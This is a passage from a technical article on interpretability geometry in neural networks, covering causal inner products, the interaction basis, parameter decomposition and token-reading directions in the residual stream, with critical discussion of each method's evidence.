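| Whitening | 0.25 − 1 = −0.75 | −0.6 | 127° |
| Effect on the output | 9 − 1 = 8 | 0.8 | 37° |

The concepts are partly opposed under one invariant rule and similar under the other. Both results are correct, because whitening compares directions relative to how activations usually vary, while the Jacobian compares their effects. Invariance gives no reason to prefer either rule, just as it gave no reason to prefer either of Theiss and colleagues' two rules for choosing among equivalent networks. A researcher who reports an angle has to explain why the rule used to measure it suits the question.

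### An inner product from the vocabulary

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, base their rule on meaning. They study the last step of a language model, where a vector λ represents the text so far, each word y has an unembedding vector γ(y), and the probability of y is proportional to exp(λᵀγ(y)). For any invertible matrix A, replacing γ with Aγ and λ with A⁻ᵀλ leaves every probability unchanged, so the training objective doesn't determine which inner product to use.

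This argument considers only the softmax. In a transformer, λ is the output of the final normalisation, and applying a general A there would require an extra matrix. Most of these changes therefore preserve the loss but can't be made by adjusting the existing weights, so the architecture constrains the geometry of the residual stream more than the softmax does. Training may constrain it further. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that gradient descent tends towards solutions in which independent concepts are almost orthogonal in the ordinary Euclidean sense.

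Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. Language and gender are separable because they can be combined in any way, as in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't be changed from English into both languages at once. A causal inner product makes every causally separable pair orthogonal.

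To find one, they assume that if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept tells us nothing about its value on a separable one. This leads to

⟨u, w⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ w

where u and w are differences between unembedding vectors, such as γ("queen") − γ("king"), and the covariance counts every word in the vocabulary equally. The formula is whitening again, applied to words instead of activations. It gives the same value for every A.

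The rule also lets us turn a probe into a steering vector. A concept's direction u in the unembedding space acts as a probe, and Cov(γ)⁻¹u is the matching steering vector. In theory, adding this vector changes the target concept without affecting separable ones. Park and colleagues report evidence from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 that the inner product reflects the meaning of concepts.

Their requirements still don't determine a unique answer. An inner product in d dimensions has d(d + 1)/2 free numbers, and orthogonality fixes d(d − 1)/2 of them, which leaves one per dimension. Park and colleagues set all of these to 1 and say they have no principle for preferring that choice.

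A more serious objection is that whitening may make almost any two concepts orthogonal. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeated a follow-up study's analysis of Gemma-2B with categories that should not have fit the pattern. Words for joy were nearly orthogonal to sadness, although we would expect opposites to have a negative cosine. Meaningless categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", gave the same pattern. So did real categories with a random, untrained unembedding matrix.

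High dimension explains much of this. If the space had at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, whitening could make all the word vectors orthogonal, whatever they meant. Real models have fewer dimensions, but random directions in d dimensions still have a typical cosine of only about 1/√d. The cosines between separable concepts would be evidence of separability only if they were clearly smaller than that. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which compares concepts across languages, still treats values near zero as a sign of approximate separability. Large values are more informative, because chance rarely produces them.

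### The interaction basis

The interaction basis combines the two rules from the earlier example, using the activations to fix lengths and the later computation to fix axes. Its theory starts from how much freedom a trained network's weights have. Bushnaq and colleagues measure a change to the weights by the mean squared difference it makes to the outputs. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings for which this difference is below ε. They define the effective parameter count as

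N_eff = 2ε · d(log V)/dε

If K weights each add a squared term to the difference and the others have no effect, V is proportional to ε^(K/2) and the formula gives K. A weight whose effect grows as the fourth power of the change counts as half a parameter.

"Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability" identifies three sources of redundancy: activations that don't span all of a layer's dimensions, gradients that don't span them, and ReLU neurons that switch on for the same inputs. The paper's interaction basis removes the first two.

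Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested a practical version. They whiten a layer's activations and drop directions with almost no variance. Then they collect the Jacobians to the next layer over many inputs, stack them into one tall matrix, and rotate the axes to match its singular vectors. They drop directions with almost no effect on the next layer and use the singular values to scale the rest. The procedure starts at the last layer and works backwards, since each basis depends on the one after it.

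Whitening removes everything about the old coordinates except a rotation, and the Jacobians determine that rotation. Let J now be the Jacobian to the next layer's features, and let G be the average of JᵀJ. The resulting directions are the eigenvectors of ΣG. A change of coordinates D turns this matrix into D(ΣG)D⁻¹, so its eigenvalues stay the same and each eigenvector v becomes Dv, as a writing vector should. The directions are therefore equivariant under all of GL(d), unlike principal components. A direction that affects nothing later gets eigenvalue zero, even if it has the largest variance and PCA would rank it first.

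The method worked best on small image classifiers. In each of five networks trained on CIFAR-10, it needed fewer connections between layers than PCA to stay within 0.1 percentage points of the original accuracy. It also found a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles, while PCA spread this distinction over several. When the researchers set that direction to its average value for the correct group, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. Some improvement is unsurprising because the intervention supplies the correct group, but the result does show that the network uses the direction to distinguish animals from vehicles.

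Results were mixed for five small transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113. In the middle layers, the PCA basis had about 14 irrelevant directions and the new basis had 3. The new basis needed fewer connections than PCA across the attention layer in all five models, but across the MLP in only three. Its directions were no more likely than PCA's to track a single frequency, the natural unit of the algorithm these models learn.

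In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but a random sample of the others made little sense. Bushnaq and colleagues found the directions no more interpretable than principal components and less interpretable than SAE features. They could remove slightly more connections in the new basis, but the difference was noisy. They suspect that the method fails on language models because it can find at most as many features as a layer has dimensions, whereas superposition would let the layer represent more. The directions don't depend on how the weights are stored, but that isn't enough to make them meaningful.

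### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition avoids this limit by dividing up the weights. It writes all of a network's weights θ as a sum of components,

θ = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_n

and looks for a sum in which each input needs only a few components. There can be more components than a layer has dimensions, and one component can include weights from several layers.

The head with two features shows how this differs from singular vectors. We can write its matrix as the sum of one component that reads along (1, 0) and another that reads along (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1, −0.75) contains only the first feature, since its dot product with (0.6, 0.8) is zero, so the first component alone gives the correct output, (1, 0). The singular vectors split that output into (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), so both of their components are needed. A search for components that are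 rarely needed together can therefore separate features that singular vectors mix, provided the features don't always occur together.

The approach also respects weight symmetries. Reordering neurons, rotating the residual stream and changing coordinates inside a head are all linear maps on the full list of weights. If g is such a map and the components c₁, c₂ and so on add up to θ, then gc₁, gc₂ and so on add up to gθ. Removing gcᵢ from gθ has the same effect as removing cᵢ from θ, because g preserves the function for every setting of the weights, including θ − cᵢ.

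The search needs a rule for what counts as a good component, and that rule can make the result depend on the choice of coordinates again. Counting a component's rank in each weight matrix avoids this, because invertible maps preserve rank. A penalty on the size of its weights is unchanged by rotations but can change under stretches inside a head. Even a rule that doesn't depend on coordinates reflects a preference about what a mechanism should look like.

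### Directions that later layers read

Some recent work looks for directions that are special because of the information they carry. In August 2026, Guda proposed organising the residual stream around the unembedding vector of the token the model is about to predict. The method removes this direction and sorts the remaining ones by how much the stream varies along them across prompts. Rotating the stream rotates all of these directions with it, but the starting direction changes with each prediction, so the method doesn't give a fixed basis.

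Guda reports that the predicted token's direction lies 84 to 87 degrees from the main directions of variation, and finds this striking. But random directions in 4,096 dimensions are typically even closer to perpendicular, at about 89 degrees.

About 70% of the way through each of ten models, Guda randomly rotated the activation within one group of directions at every step of text generation. Rotating the most variable group changed the first generated token for 64% of prompts. Rotating the next group first changed the text after about five or six tokens on average, and rotating 12 random directions first changed it after about 23.

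This doesn't show that the predicted token organises the stream. Rotating a group with more variance moves the activation further, so we would expect larger and earlier changes anyway. Because the predicted direction is almost perpendicular to the main directions of variation, removing it should hardly change those directions. Guda acknowledges that the random control is imperfect and that nobody has yet repeated the analysis around a different token.

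Guda compares the result with work that Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduced on 6 July. In the full paper, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, define directions by their average effect on what a model might say. For each layer ℓ, they compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

over a thousand prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final is its value at the last layer. If W_U is the unembedding matrix, each row of W_U J_ℓ is a reading vector for one token. Rotating the stream by R turns these rows into the rows of W_U J_ℓ R⁻¹, so the vector for "soccer" in one copy of the model corresponds to the vector for "soccer" in the other.

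Most experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the model had to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and then name it. The researchers split each concept vector into a part made of 16 of these token directions and a remainder, then tried to change the model's choice by swapping one part or the other. The first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of a concept vector's variance. At equal strength, swapping it put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

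The directions are defined by their effect on output tokens, so their influence on the model's output partly follows from the definition. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also examined the weights. In the middle layers, the next MLP block responded up to about ten times as strongly to these directions as to random ones, while its response to the output directions of single neurons was about average. This evidence isn't fully independent of the definition, since J_ℓ already includes the effect of the next MLP. The test also feeds in each direction by itself, without the rest of a normal activation.

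The test on attention heads has a better control. Gurnee and colleagues used W_O W_V to look for heads that strongly copy these directions from one token to another. They then repeated the search after randomly rotating the whole set of directions, but not the model. The rotation preserves the directions' lengths and the angles between them, but the best heads for the rotated set stood out much less. The result therefore depends on where the directions point relative to the weights, not only on their lengths and angles.

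When the researchers switched off the top 1% of these heads, the rate at which the model reported a concept they had inserted fell from 0.54 to 0.09. Switching off equally many random heads in the same layers didn't reduce it. Switching off the top heads changed the model's most likely next token in ordinary text at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

These directions still don't form a basis, because there is one for every token in the vocabulary, far more than the stream has dimensions. Many combinations of them can therefore produce the same activation. Gurnee and colleagues choose a combination of at most about 25 directions, using ordinary distance to judge the fit. These combinations account for no more than 10% of the variance in the activations, and the method gives no axes for the rest.
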